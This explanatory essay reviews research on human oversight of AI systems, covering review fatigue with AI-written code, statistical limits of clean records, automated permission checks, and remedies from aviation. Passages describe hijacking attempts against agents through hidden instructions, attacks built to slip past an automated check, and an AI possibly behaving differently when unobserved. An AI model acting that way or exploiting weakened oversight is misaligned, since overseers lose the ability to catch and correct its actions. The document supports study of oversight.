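Software companies usually also have a colleague review a proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied these reviews at a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling productivity with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90 per cent.

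The number of merged pull requests per developer roughly doubled by April 2026, and each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, and when people reviewed one, they increasingly approved it without comment. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue. But the share of changes the company later reversed stayed flat, and so did the fixes developers made after merging. If human review had been catching many serious errors, we would expect more of them to get through once it became less thorough.

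This is the best evidence in the section that less human checking can be harmless. It may have been harmless here because the AI's code was good enough to need less review, because the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or because human review had caught few serious defects in the first place. In any of these cases, developers who wrote fewer comments were using their time sensibly. They also had twice the work, so they may have been overloaded rather than complacent.

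Flat rates are less reassuring than they first appear, though. If a company reverses 2 per cent of its changes and merges 1,000, it reverses 20. If it merges 2,000 at the same rate, it reverses 40. A flat rate with twice the output therefore means about twice as many reversals, and customers experience the number of faults rather than the rate. The rate also counts only problems that somebody noticed. Let b be the share of merged changes with a serious defect, and n the share of those defects that someone later finds and reverses. The rate of reversals is

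b × n

If b rose from 2 to 4 per cent while n fell from 80 to 40 per cent, the rate would stay at 1.6 per cent. That could happen if the developers who read the code less closely were also slower to discover what was wrong with it. The records contain no evidence that this happened. A serious fault in a product that customers use every day is hard to overlook for long, but some faults, such as security weaknesses, can stay hidden for years.

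He and colleagues describe the company as an unusually favourable place to introduce AI, with unlimited access to commercial tools. They also caution that differences between AI-written and other pull requests may reflect the kind of work involved. The study measured how much people reviewed and what visibly went wrong afterwards, but not how many defects reviewers would have caught in a given piece of code.

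*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in 332 active open-source projects, the share of merged pull requests (accepted code changes) that a person had reviewed was 3 to 12 percentage points lower for AI-written ones. But there was no consistent gap when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The overall gap could come from a few prolific people whose work usually goes unreviewed. If so, reviewers may be trusting those people rather than their AI.

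People who review less can also be selective about what they skip. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in projects that sometimes accept changes without review, 69 per cent of agents' pull requests for tests went unreviewed, compared with 25 per cent of those for bug fixes. The shares for human pull requests varied much less, from 8 to 14 per cent. Project members seem to focus on the changes that could do more damage, as a sensible overseer would. Review of agents' work also became more common during the study, whereas we would expect it to become less common if people steadily grew complacent as they got used to AI.

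*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without explicit review. Among these pull requests, contributors who had little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members, while the pattern was reversed for purely human work. Reviewers do not seem to have been focusing on the riskiest changes, because newcomers are less likely to know how a change could break the rest of the program. However, the newcomers' changes may have been smaller or simpler.

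When people do review AI-written code, they may examine it more than a colleague's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect closer scrutiny or more problems in the code. The figure also covers only code that somebody chose to review, so AI-written changes could still be more likely to get no human review.

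## Does oversight weaken as AI becomes more capable?

People probably oversee an AI system less well as it gets better at the same task, because they have less reason to check its work and less practice doing the work themselves. This doesn't necessarily make AI more dangerous, since better AI also makes fewer mistakes.

Mica Endsley's automation conundrum, which she set out in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), is that more reliable automation leaves its operators less aware and less able to take over. The argument about AI adds a step about authority:

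1. More capable AI fails less often at a given task.
2. People check a system less when it rarely fails, and they lose the skill they would need to judge its work.
3. A good record leads people to give the system more authority.
4. Therefore the failures that remain meet weaker oversight and can do more harm.

The conclusion concerns each remaining failure, not the number of failures. Total harm could therefore fall even if every premise is true.

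### How strong is each premise?

There is good evidence that more capable AI fails less often, at least on average. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. They ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions and made some of the agents' tools fail. The newer models were substantially more accurate and broke fewer rules, such as the one against charging customers the wrong amount, although rare severe violations remained.

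But in other respects the newer models were only slightly more dependable. Many still succeeded on one run of a task and failed on the next. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average this over all tasks. Suppose one agent always succeeds at four-fifths of its tasks and always fails at the rest, while another succeeds in four-fifths of its runs at every task. Both are right 80 per cent of the time, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.36. An overseer can learn which of the first agent's tasks to check, but has to check all of the second's.

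The experiments with gauges and recruiters moderately support the claim that people check reliable systems less, but most of the machines in those experiments failed far more often than a good autopilot does. Dissanayake and colleagues also note that researchers understand little about how oversight changes as someone keeps working with an AI agent. The evidence for the claim about skill is stronger for people who learn a job with AI than for experts, and most studies have measured how well people do a task, not how well they judge it.

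As in Dell'Acqua's model of the recruiters, people may also check less because it isn't worth the effort. Suppose an employer pays a bonus B for each correct result, a check costs the worker k in effort, and a check catches a share c of the AI's failures. If the AI fails at a rate f, checking is worth the effort only when

B > k / (f × c)

If c is 80 per cent, the bonus must exceed 12.5 times the cost of a check when the AI fails in one case out of ten, and 1,250 times when it fails in one out of 1,000. Building on work by Bastani and Cachon, *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final result, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI improves. The proof assumes rational workers who weigh only pay and effort, and it does not cover employers who reward the checking itself.

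People clearly give AI agents more authority over time, but it is less clear that good performance is the reason. According to Anthropic, the share of Claude Code users with a rule that approved some commands automatically was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks in mid-2026. Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Some of them may have been tired of the requests. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, adopted an automated check because permission fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. If people hand over authority because supervision is annoying, an agent can gain more authority than its record justifies.

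### What a clean record proves

Even a perfect record justifies less than it seems to. Suppose an agent has carried out n independent actions without a failure. If its true failure rate were f, the chance of a record that clean would be (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley, a Canadian statistician, called *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

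After an agent takes 10,000 actions without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If a company then lets it take a million actions a day, the company cannot rule out 300 failures a day, although the true number could be zero. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would require three million actions without a failure.

The rule assumes that the actions are independent. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this fails for agents, because memory and tool use make each step depend on earlier ones. Repeated tests can also lack independence. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try to hijack agents by hiding malicious instructions in the material they read. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios ten times each on three Claude models running with Anthropic's automated check, and none of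 the 720 attempts on each model succeeded. If all the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate for each model is about 0.4 per cent. If the ten attempts in a scenario always have the same result, there were effectively only 72 trials, and the bound is about 4 per cent.

The rule also holds only if future work resembles past work, and failures can be concentrated in a few kinds of request. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) generated many variations on a set of mathematics problems and found that a small set of inputs produced failures at disproportionately high rates. Suppose an agent always fails on one kind of request and never on any other, and that kind makes up 1 in 100,000 of the requests it gets. It has about a 90 per cent chance of handling 10,000 requests without a failure. If it is then given a job in which 1 request in 100 is of that kind, its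 failure rate rises a thousandfold, to 1 per cent.

If an agent could only read files, its clean record is no evidence about whether it will delete the wrong ones once it has permission to delete. When people give an agent new powers because of its record, the 3/n bound does not apply to what it does with them. An updated model may also fail on requests that the old one handled well.

Developers can learn much more by measuring how close a system came to failing than by waiting for it to fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test request would produce a harmful answer, even when such answers were rare. They then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to much larger numbers of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were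 within a factor of ten of the true value. However, the method depends on people using the system after release in the way the developers tested it.

### How AI differs from an autopilot

Much of the evidence about oversight comes from autopilots, plant controllers and simulations of them. A pilot who sets a heading can compare it with the one the aircraft is flying. An AI agent may instead be asked to improve a company's billing system, a task with many acceptable results and no single correct answer to check against. The overseer may also have asked for help because they couldn't do the job themselves, which makes checking the work the impossible task Bainbridge described.

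Wrong AI output can also look as good as correct output. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley observes that people judge information by cues such as its source, its age and whether it conflicts with other information. A chatbot's fluent, confident answer can hide all of these. She cites a test in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 topics known for misinformation. That result is now old, and greater accuracy would reduce such errors without making the rest easier to spot. Older machines can mislead people in this way too. The GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* displayed a plausible but wrong position for more than a day.

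Overseers often don't realise that they have lost track of what a system is doing, so they may not know when to check it more carefully. Endsley reports that a meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very weak correlation between people's actual situation awareness and their estimates of it. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46 per cent believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45 per cent reported increased complacency.

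Agents can also produce more work than people can review, a problem that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls oversight saturation. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer with a backlog of AI-written drafts. When risky drafts become more common, the backlog grows and the reviewer's time becomes more valuable, so the reviewer lets more of them through unread, despite knowing that the AI has got worse. In one numerical example, the reviewer at first reads any draft with a perceived error risk above about 11 per cent, and later only those above about 33 per cent.

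Thousands of copies of one model can make the same mistake at once. Aviation has this problem on a smaller scale. According to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, investigators attributed both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, to a new system that pushed the nose down automatically. But more people also have a chance to notice a shared mistake. If 100 overseers each independently have a 5 per cent chance of spotting the same error, the chance that at least one will is more than 99 per cent. That helps only if that person reports the error and somebody can correct the other copies in time.

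Developers also replace or update AI models often, whereas a pilot may fly the same type of aircraft for years and learn how it behaves. Endsley points out that a system based on machine learning can change without its users realising, leaving them with an outdated picture of what it can do. Frequent changes could make people more watchful, as alternating reliability did in the gauge experiments, but probably only if people notice the changes. An AI system might also behave differently when nobody is observing it, which would make its record under supervision a poor guide to how it behaves unsupervised.

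### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while approving the agent's actions, keeping track of its plan and foreseeing side effects. With so much to review, people take shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will follow its plan. Over time, using AI also weakens the critical thinking and subject knowledge they would need to oversee it better.

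The slogan is stronger than the evidence for it. Much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite is about people who use AI to write, learn or make decisions, so it is more relevant to the effects of delegating work than of overseeing it. Someone who spends the day looking for an AI's mistakes might get better at finding them, as the programmers who reviewed an agent's code did between their first and second rounds. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on users' own accounts of losing focus and on early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but neither measures how well people catch errors.

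They also propose a feedback loop. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback and often judge agents by signals such as whether users approve of their work. A tired user may approve a plan without reading it properly. If developers count that approval as a success, training could, without anyone intending it, favour plans that are easy to approve because they are confident, smooth and oversimplified. Such plans would make later users less careful, so those users' approvals would be even worse evidence of good work.

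The loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop. Research they cite gives one link some support, since users preferred and trusted AI models that flattered them. But they give no example of careless approvals making the next version of an agent harder to oversee. Developers could weaken the loop by training agents on whether the agents' work was correct. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers are moving from human feedback towards feedback from other AI systems, which they take as a further reason not to count on people to correct AI. This shift also weakens the case for their loop, because careless human approvals would have less influence on training.

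Mitchell and colleagues respond to three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that judging a page of search results is much easier than following a plan with many steps while an agent carries it out, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. These are good reasons to expect people to adapt slowly, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt.

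Another objection is that better tools, such as explanations and detailed logs, will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they point out that people rarely study explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no interface can fully make up for long, tiring sessions or an overseer who lacks the right skills. Their reply is convincing against tools that give people more to read, but less so against tools that reduce how much people have to check.

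The remaining objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers can train AI to do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that regulations and safety frameworks require oversight now, and that training on the preferences of inattentive users could reward the wrong behaviour. These are good reasons not to abandon oversight altogether, but they do not rule out having machines do most of the checking.

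### Why total harm could still fall

Fewer failures get through if they become rarer faster than people's miss rate grows. The number also depends on the amount of work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) imagines a review agency whose workload triples because of AI, while better screening makes each decision half as likely to be wrong. Harmful approvals still rise by 50 per cent. But the agency also handles three times as many applications, many of which may be valuable, and halving the error rate again would bring harmful approvals to a quarter below their original number.

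Capable AI may not look reliable to its users, because they give it harder work. If people moved on to harder tasks whenever an AI succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, they would continue to see it fail at about one task in five, however capable it became, and would have little reason to grow complacent. They might still grow complacent about the easy tasks they continue to delegate, where failures would be rarer than ever. Seeing obvious failures may also do little to make people look for subtle ones.

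Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands provides the strongest evidence against relying on people. Human testers refused 13.6 per cent of the commands, while the automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands and did no worse in long sessions. The published counts also show how much adding the testers to the check would have helped.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
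| Check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The check alone would have stopped 89.0 per cent of the 1,053 commands. Adding the testers would have raised that to 89.6 per cent, or 943 commands. The testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked but only 5 per cent of those it allowed, which only they could have stopped. Perhaps the commands that the check allowed also looked less dangerous to people.

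This comparison omits false alarms. A check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its check blocked harmless ones in the experiment. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have got through. Attackers who adapt to a check may get more through. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to exploit the check's weaknesses. The check missed 12 per cent of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 per cent afterwards.

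The automated check also did better in Anthropic's records of real use, but these are harder to interpret. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. People may prefer manual approval for risky work. The safety systems may also have flagged more harmless sessions among those with the automated check, which would lower its percentage without preventing any harm.

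An automated check doesn't remove the need for oversight. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that if a person remains accountable for the result, somebody has to verify the check itself, and this chain ends with a human reviewer who has limited time. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to the systems businesses run on. If the automated check handles everything else, reviewers may have had little practice when one of these changes arrives.

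### What would separate the two views

Records of approvals and interruptions fit both views. Researchers could test between them by having people oversee AI systems with different failure rates on the same job for several months, then planting the same few errors in each system's work. If oversight weakens as AI improves, people overseeing the more reliable system should catch fewer of the planted errors. If they catch just as many, either people don't check reliable systems less closely in that kind of work, or checking less closely didn't make them miss more errors.

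An organisation could not tell from a lower catch rate whether harm had increased. It would have to record the harm from failures that nobody caught in time, including those discovered months later, and compare it across generations of AI. If total harm fell while agents gained authority, the optimists would be right about the outcome, even if people were paying less attention, as the pessimists expect. If total harm rose, a comparison with teams whose agents had kept the same permissions and workload would help show how much of the increase came from giving agents more power.

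The feedback loop needs a different test. Developers could train one copy of a model on approvals from rested reviewers who had examined its work, and another on approvals from tired reviewers who had skimmed it. New reviewers would then look for errors in the work of both copies without knowing which was which. If the copy trained on tired reviewers' approvals made more errors, that would show only that poor feedback produces worse AI. If the feedback loop is real, the new reviewers should also catch a smaller share of that copy's errors.

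## What keeps human overseers effective?

In experiments, people catch more of a machine's failures after briefly doing its job by hand, or after it has failed during their training. Warning them about automation bias helps less, and in one well-known experiment giving them a partner made no difference. Most of these experiments lasted a few hours, so nobody knows how long the benefits last.

Bainbridge described a paradox in which automating a process leaves the operator with a task that only someone already controlling the process can do. Designers can sometimes remove that task, and she thought a process should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. An aircraft cannot shut down in flight, so it needs other remedies, which either give the overseer some of the work back or make failures easier to notice.

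### Returning control at intervals

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a ten-minute return to manual work. People steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while automation watched the engine gauges. In the middle of the second of three half-hour sessions, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In another group, each person took over only if their monitoring had fallen below a set standard. The control groups never took over.

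Every group caught a low proportion of the automation's failures for the first 40 minutes. After a ten-minute manual period, both groups that could take over the gauges caught significantly more. The 90-minute experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it can't show whether the improvement would have lasted a whole shift.

It is also unclear why the manual period helped. Doing the job may have reminded people what a fault looks like, or the interruption may have stopped them from settling into a fixed view of the automation. They probably saw far more faults than usual, too. If malfunctions came as often as in the earlier gauge experiments, each person dealt with 16 in those ten minutes instead of the few that the automation missed. An experimenter could test whether the extra faults mattered by giving people manual control of the gauges for ten minutes with no malfunctions.

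Designers have since built many forms of adaptive automation, which adjusts how much the machine does as conditions change. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies of it. Measures of safety and failure handling improved by about 0.30 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.55. Task performance improved by about 0.35 and workload by about 0.50. The paper does not list the individual effects behind these figures. The comparison conditions included manual work, so some of the benefit may come from having automation at all.

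The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) raises the same problem in a review of adaptive automation. Several of the studies it covers compared adaptive automation only with manual control. A better-controlled 2009 study included automation that never changed. Students supervising unmanned vehicles noticed more changes on a map with adaptive automation than with fixed automation, but their situation awareness was no better.

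But the automation in that study helped people when they were doing badly, whereas the 1996 experiment gave them more to do. Helping an overloaded operator can improve performance without making the operator better at catching the machine's failures. The later research is therefore weaker evidence for periodically returning control to people than the shared name suggests.

Switching between manual and automatic control can also be disruptive. The NRC describes a Tetris experiment in which switches in either direction interrupted players' mental rotation of the blocks. The switches followed a fixed schedule and may have come at bad moments. In another study, people who chose when to switch performed better and felt more confident than people whose automation changed with their performance, but they also had a higher workload. Operators who are given the choice may also rarely practise manual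 control. Only two of the 16 pilots in Casner's simulator ever flew with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

### Practice by hand

Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process themselves for a short period in each shift. She added, "If this suggestion is laughable then simulator practice must be provided." A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but people can learn fast, accurate reactions only on a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to cover general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

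Aviation regulators have adopted a version of her proposal. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert called *Manual Flight Operations*, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published similar advice that year. Both are recommendations, but a US rule adopted later in 2013 made some manual exercises compulsory in simulator training, including flying with unreliable airspeed readings. Airlines had until 2019 to comply with that part of the rule.

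The advice fits the finding that recent practice predicted how accurately airline pilots flew by hand. But Casner's pilots flew fairly well by hand when their instruments worked, and did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer or deal with instrument faults. An hour of hand-flying on a clear day mostly exercises the skill pilots least need to practice. The compulsory exercise with unreliable airspeed is closer to what they found hard, since 15 of the 16 pilots set off the stall warning when their airspeed readings were wrong.

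Hand-flying also occupies the pilot doing it and leaves more of the monitoring to the other pilot, so regulators want it done when workload is low. The equivalent in a power plant would be a quiet period of normal operation. According to the NRC, the US reactor designer NuScale planned to have operators periodically do tasks by hand that its plant normally automates.

A company that uses AI agents could similarly have its staff do a tenth of their tasks without AI. If AI doubles their speed, doing so would reduce total output by about 9 per cent. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the overseers need to be good at. Someone who only judges an agent's work may gain more from practice at finding errors than from practice at doing the task.

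### Meeting failures in training

People often miss a machine's first failure because they have never seen it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tried giving people that experience in training. They used a version of the spacecraft life-support simulation described earlier, with an aid that raised an alarm when a fault occurred, diagnosed it and recommended repairs. The participants, all engineering students, learned to find faults by hand and were told that the aid could fail. The aid then raised no alarm for two of the ten training faults for about half of the participants, and worked perfectly for the rest.

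In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. It missed another three faults later and misdiagnosed the last fault of the session.

| | Heard that the aid could fail | Also saw it miss two faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
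| Missed the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |

The percentages for the first fault appear to represent 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11. With groups this small, the true miss rates could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent and about 2 to 52 per cent, respectively. A difference this large is still unlikely to be due to chance.

By the second missed alarm, the two groups were nearly equal. A real failure had taught the untrained students what the others had learned in training. Training therefore helps by letting operators experience their first failure where it does no harm. This matters most for machines that rarely fail but do great damage when they do, because letting an operator learn from a real failure is too dangerous.

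The training did not make students more alert to other kinds of failure. It made no difference to how thoroughly they checked the aid's diagnoses, and 74 per cent of them followed the wrong one. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more closely but did not make them watch for missing alarms. Bahner and colleagues concluded that trainees need to experience failures of each main function. That is feasible for an aid with two functions, but much harder for an AI agent that writes programs, searches the web and sends messages, because its developers cannot list every way it might fail.

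These results qualify the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias, because training reduced one kind of error but not another. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and two colleagues found that training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss events that the machine did not flag.

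### Planted failures during the work

Airports test luggage screeners while they work, using a method called threat image projection. The X-ray machine can insert an artificial image of a weapon or bomb into the picture of a real bag. After the screener reports the image or lets the bag through, a message reveals that it was a test.

Making threats seem less rare to airport screeners is meant to counter the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets that seldom appear. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues reported that brief retraining reduced this problem after several other methods had failed. During the retraining, targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they were right. They then remained more willing to report a target when targets became rare again and feedback stopped. The experiment used laboratory searches, so it shows that the mechanism can work but does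 not measure the benefit at an airport.

The ideal observer from the earlier example has a d′ of 2 and treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. When failures occur in 1 case out of 1,000, this observer catches 0.7 per cent of them. Adding 110 planted failures to every 1,000 real cases makes failures 1 case in 10 and raises the catch rate to 46 per cent. However, the observer then has 110 extra cases to review and raises about 18 false alarms, where previously there were almost none.

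Planted failures also reduce the bonus needed to make checking worthwhile for the overseer. In the earlier example, where the AI failed once in 1,000 cases, a bonus for correct results had to exceed 1,250 times the cost of a check. If the bonus also covers planted failures, and these raise the failure rate to one in ten, it only has to exceed 12.5 times that cost. The employer can pay for catches without knowing about any of the real failures.

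Planted errors also let an organisation measure its overseers' catch rate. Without them, it would have to find the real failures that the overseers missed. If overseers catch 50 of 100 planted errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate is about 40 to 60 per cent. This rate applies to real failures only if the planted ones are equally hard to see. For example, a screener who learns to recognise artificial bomb images will score well but may still miss a real bomb.

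Others had proposed increasing the number of signals artificially. Bainbridge warned against doing this by making the computer fail more often, because the operator would stop trusting the computer. She cited a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made all the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

Her warning applies more to AI agents than to luggage screening, because an error planted in an agent's work looks like the agent's own, while a planted weapon doesn't suggest that the X-ray machine is broken. Revealing each test right afterwards, as airports do, should limit the damage to trust, but overseers might then dismiss a real error as another test. The organisation must also ensure that a planted action can do no harm if someone approves it, as Anthropic did in its experiment with dangerous commands.

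### Accountability and a second person

People don't always check a machine, even when they know it is unreliable. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task. Half had an aid that announced events such as a gauge entering its red zone. The experimenters told them that the aid was imperfect and that the instruments were always accurate.

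The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. They estimated that the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent, so overestimating its reliability cannot explain these errors. The aid still helped overall, because students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it.

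Holding people responsible might help by giving them a reason to check the machine. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and a colleague told some students that they would have to answer for their overall performance, and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups made fewer errors of automation bias. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots in *Automation Bias*, they found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, but this correlation might arise because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more.

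Professional pilots are already responsible for their passengers and risk their own lives, so an experimenter's demand for accountability may have added little. It could add more for an overseer who never meets the people affected. Accountability also has drawbacks. Overseers who are blamed only for misses will raise more false alarms, and those blamed for results they had no time to check may learn mainly to document their decisions.

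In the experiment that tested training, Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues also found that adding a second person did not help. Two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had not announced, and just as likely to follow its wrong instructions. A second person would help if the two made their errors independently. If each missed 41 per cent of unannounced events, as Skitka's students did, both would miss only about 17 per cent.

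The calculation fails because the two people are not independent. They look at the same aid, and each may rely on the other to check it. A reviewer who sees neither the machine's answer nor the first person's would give a better second opinion, but would have to redo the whole task. An organisation could use such reviewers for a sample of cases or for the most dangerous ones.

### Showing people the evidence

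Wickens thinks that more transparent displays can reduce the lumberjack effect without giving up the benefits of automation, which he calls a possible "free lunch". By transparent, he means that the display explains what the automation is doing and why, or clearly shows the raw data it is using. He says that reducing the degree of automation also makes failures less harmful, but worsens routine performance.

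His evidence comes from Fitri Trapsilawati's simulations of air traffic control, with 48 people who had experience of the job. An aid recommended how to keep two aircraft apart. After several blocks in which it was always right, it recommended a manoeuvre that would send one of them into the path of a third. Ordinary radar screens show traffic from above, which makes a conflict between climbing and descending aircraft hard to see. Half the participants also had a side view showing the aircraft's heights.

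People without the side view performed much worse when the aid first failed, and the side view greatly reduced this drop in performance. It also slightly improved routine performance and raised situation awareness. If each person contributed one first failure, each group had only 24 results, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The experiment did not compare this aid with one that only assessed the situation, and Wickens acknowledges that his claim has not yet been fully tested.

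The side view helped people judge the recommendation because it gave them information that did not come from the aid. An explanation written by an AI system is a weaker check, because the mistake that led to a wrong answer can also lead to a convincing reason for it. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had a similar problem, since the two positions they had to compare both came from the same faulty source.

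Transparency can also have drawbacks. Bainbridge argued that if operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to work in a way and at a speed they can follow, even when this is less efficient. For an AI agent that does a day's programming in an hour, this constraint could remove most of the benefit. She also suspected that a display could be too easy to read. People remember information better when they have to think about it, so an operator who takes everything in at a glance might learn little about how the process works.

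### Changing the decision

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before the machine can influence them. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several versions of this with 199 people who had help from a simulated AI. Some participants had to decide before seeing its advice, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only on request. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

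A later test suggests that deciding first has another drawback. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI system. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Deciding first can thus reduce misplaced trust in the machine but make people too confident in their own judgment. That is worthwhile if the person is often right where the machine is wrong, but not if the machine is nearly always better.

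The measure also makes no sense for an agent that carries out hundreds of steps, because the overseer would have to plan every step too. It is more practical to ask the overseer for fewer, more meaningful decisions. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than they reject individual requests, which is consistent with this idea but doesn't show that they notice dangerous plans more often.

Part of the advantage comes from arithmetic rather than psychology. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous and that a filter forwards 80 per cent of the dangerous requests and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Of every 1,000 requests, a person then sees about 11, and roughly 1 in 13 of those is dangerous. At that rate, the ideal observer with a d′ of 2 catches about 40 per cent of the dangerous requests it sees, compared with 0.7 per cent when it sees all 1,000. Because the filter forwards only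 80 per cent of the dangerous requests, the observer catches about 32 per cent of them overall, while reviewing about a hundredth as many requests.

Filtering requests before human review helps less if the most harmful requests are the ones that fool the filter into not forwarding them. Larger decisions are also harder to judge. A person who approves a plan has not seen what the agent will do if the plan goes wrong, and someone reviewing only the finished work may discover damage after it has happened.

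### Who notices when the alarm fails?

Because people are poor at waiting for rare events, Bainbridge thought operators must have automatic alarms, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". A screen can show operators what the readings ought to be, she pointed out, but they won't watch it if the controller hardly ever fails. A computer that can work out the correct readings can also compare them with the real ones and raise the alarm itself. But somebody still has to notice when that computer is wrong, and the operator is no better placed to watch it than to watch the original controller.

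Each extra alarm can reduce the number of unnoticed failures, but it also needs monitoring. Suppose that a machine fails once in 1,000 jobs and each of two alarms misses 1 per cent of the failures. If the alarms are independent, one job in ten million ends in an unnoticed failure. If both alarms miss the same 0.5 per cent of failures for the same reason, the rate rises to about one in 200,000, or 50 times as high. A third alarm with the same weakness would barely lower that rate.

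Bainbridge proposed making failures visible. A controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until the process is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to report unusual corrections and to "fail obviously" instead of slowly getting worse. She also liked a suggestion to wire the most important displays directly to the plant, so that they would still work if the computer failed. These measures help more when an alarm stops working than when it keeps working but is wrong.

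Anthropic's decision to replace most human approvals with an automated check shows the same problem in a current product. On 14 August 2026, the check became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans. Anthropic announced on 22 October that most of its Claude apps would follow. The company based the change partly on its experiment with 1,053 testers, who caught far fewer dangerous commands than the check did. It also reports that business customers who adopted the check complete about 25 per cent more code changes, though early adopters may differ from other teams.

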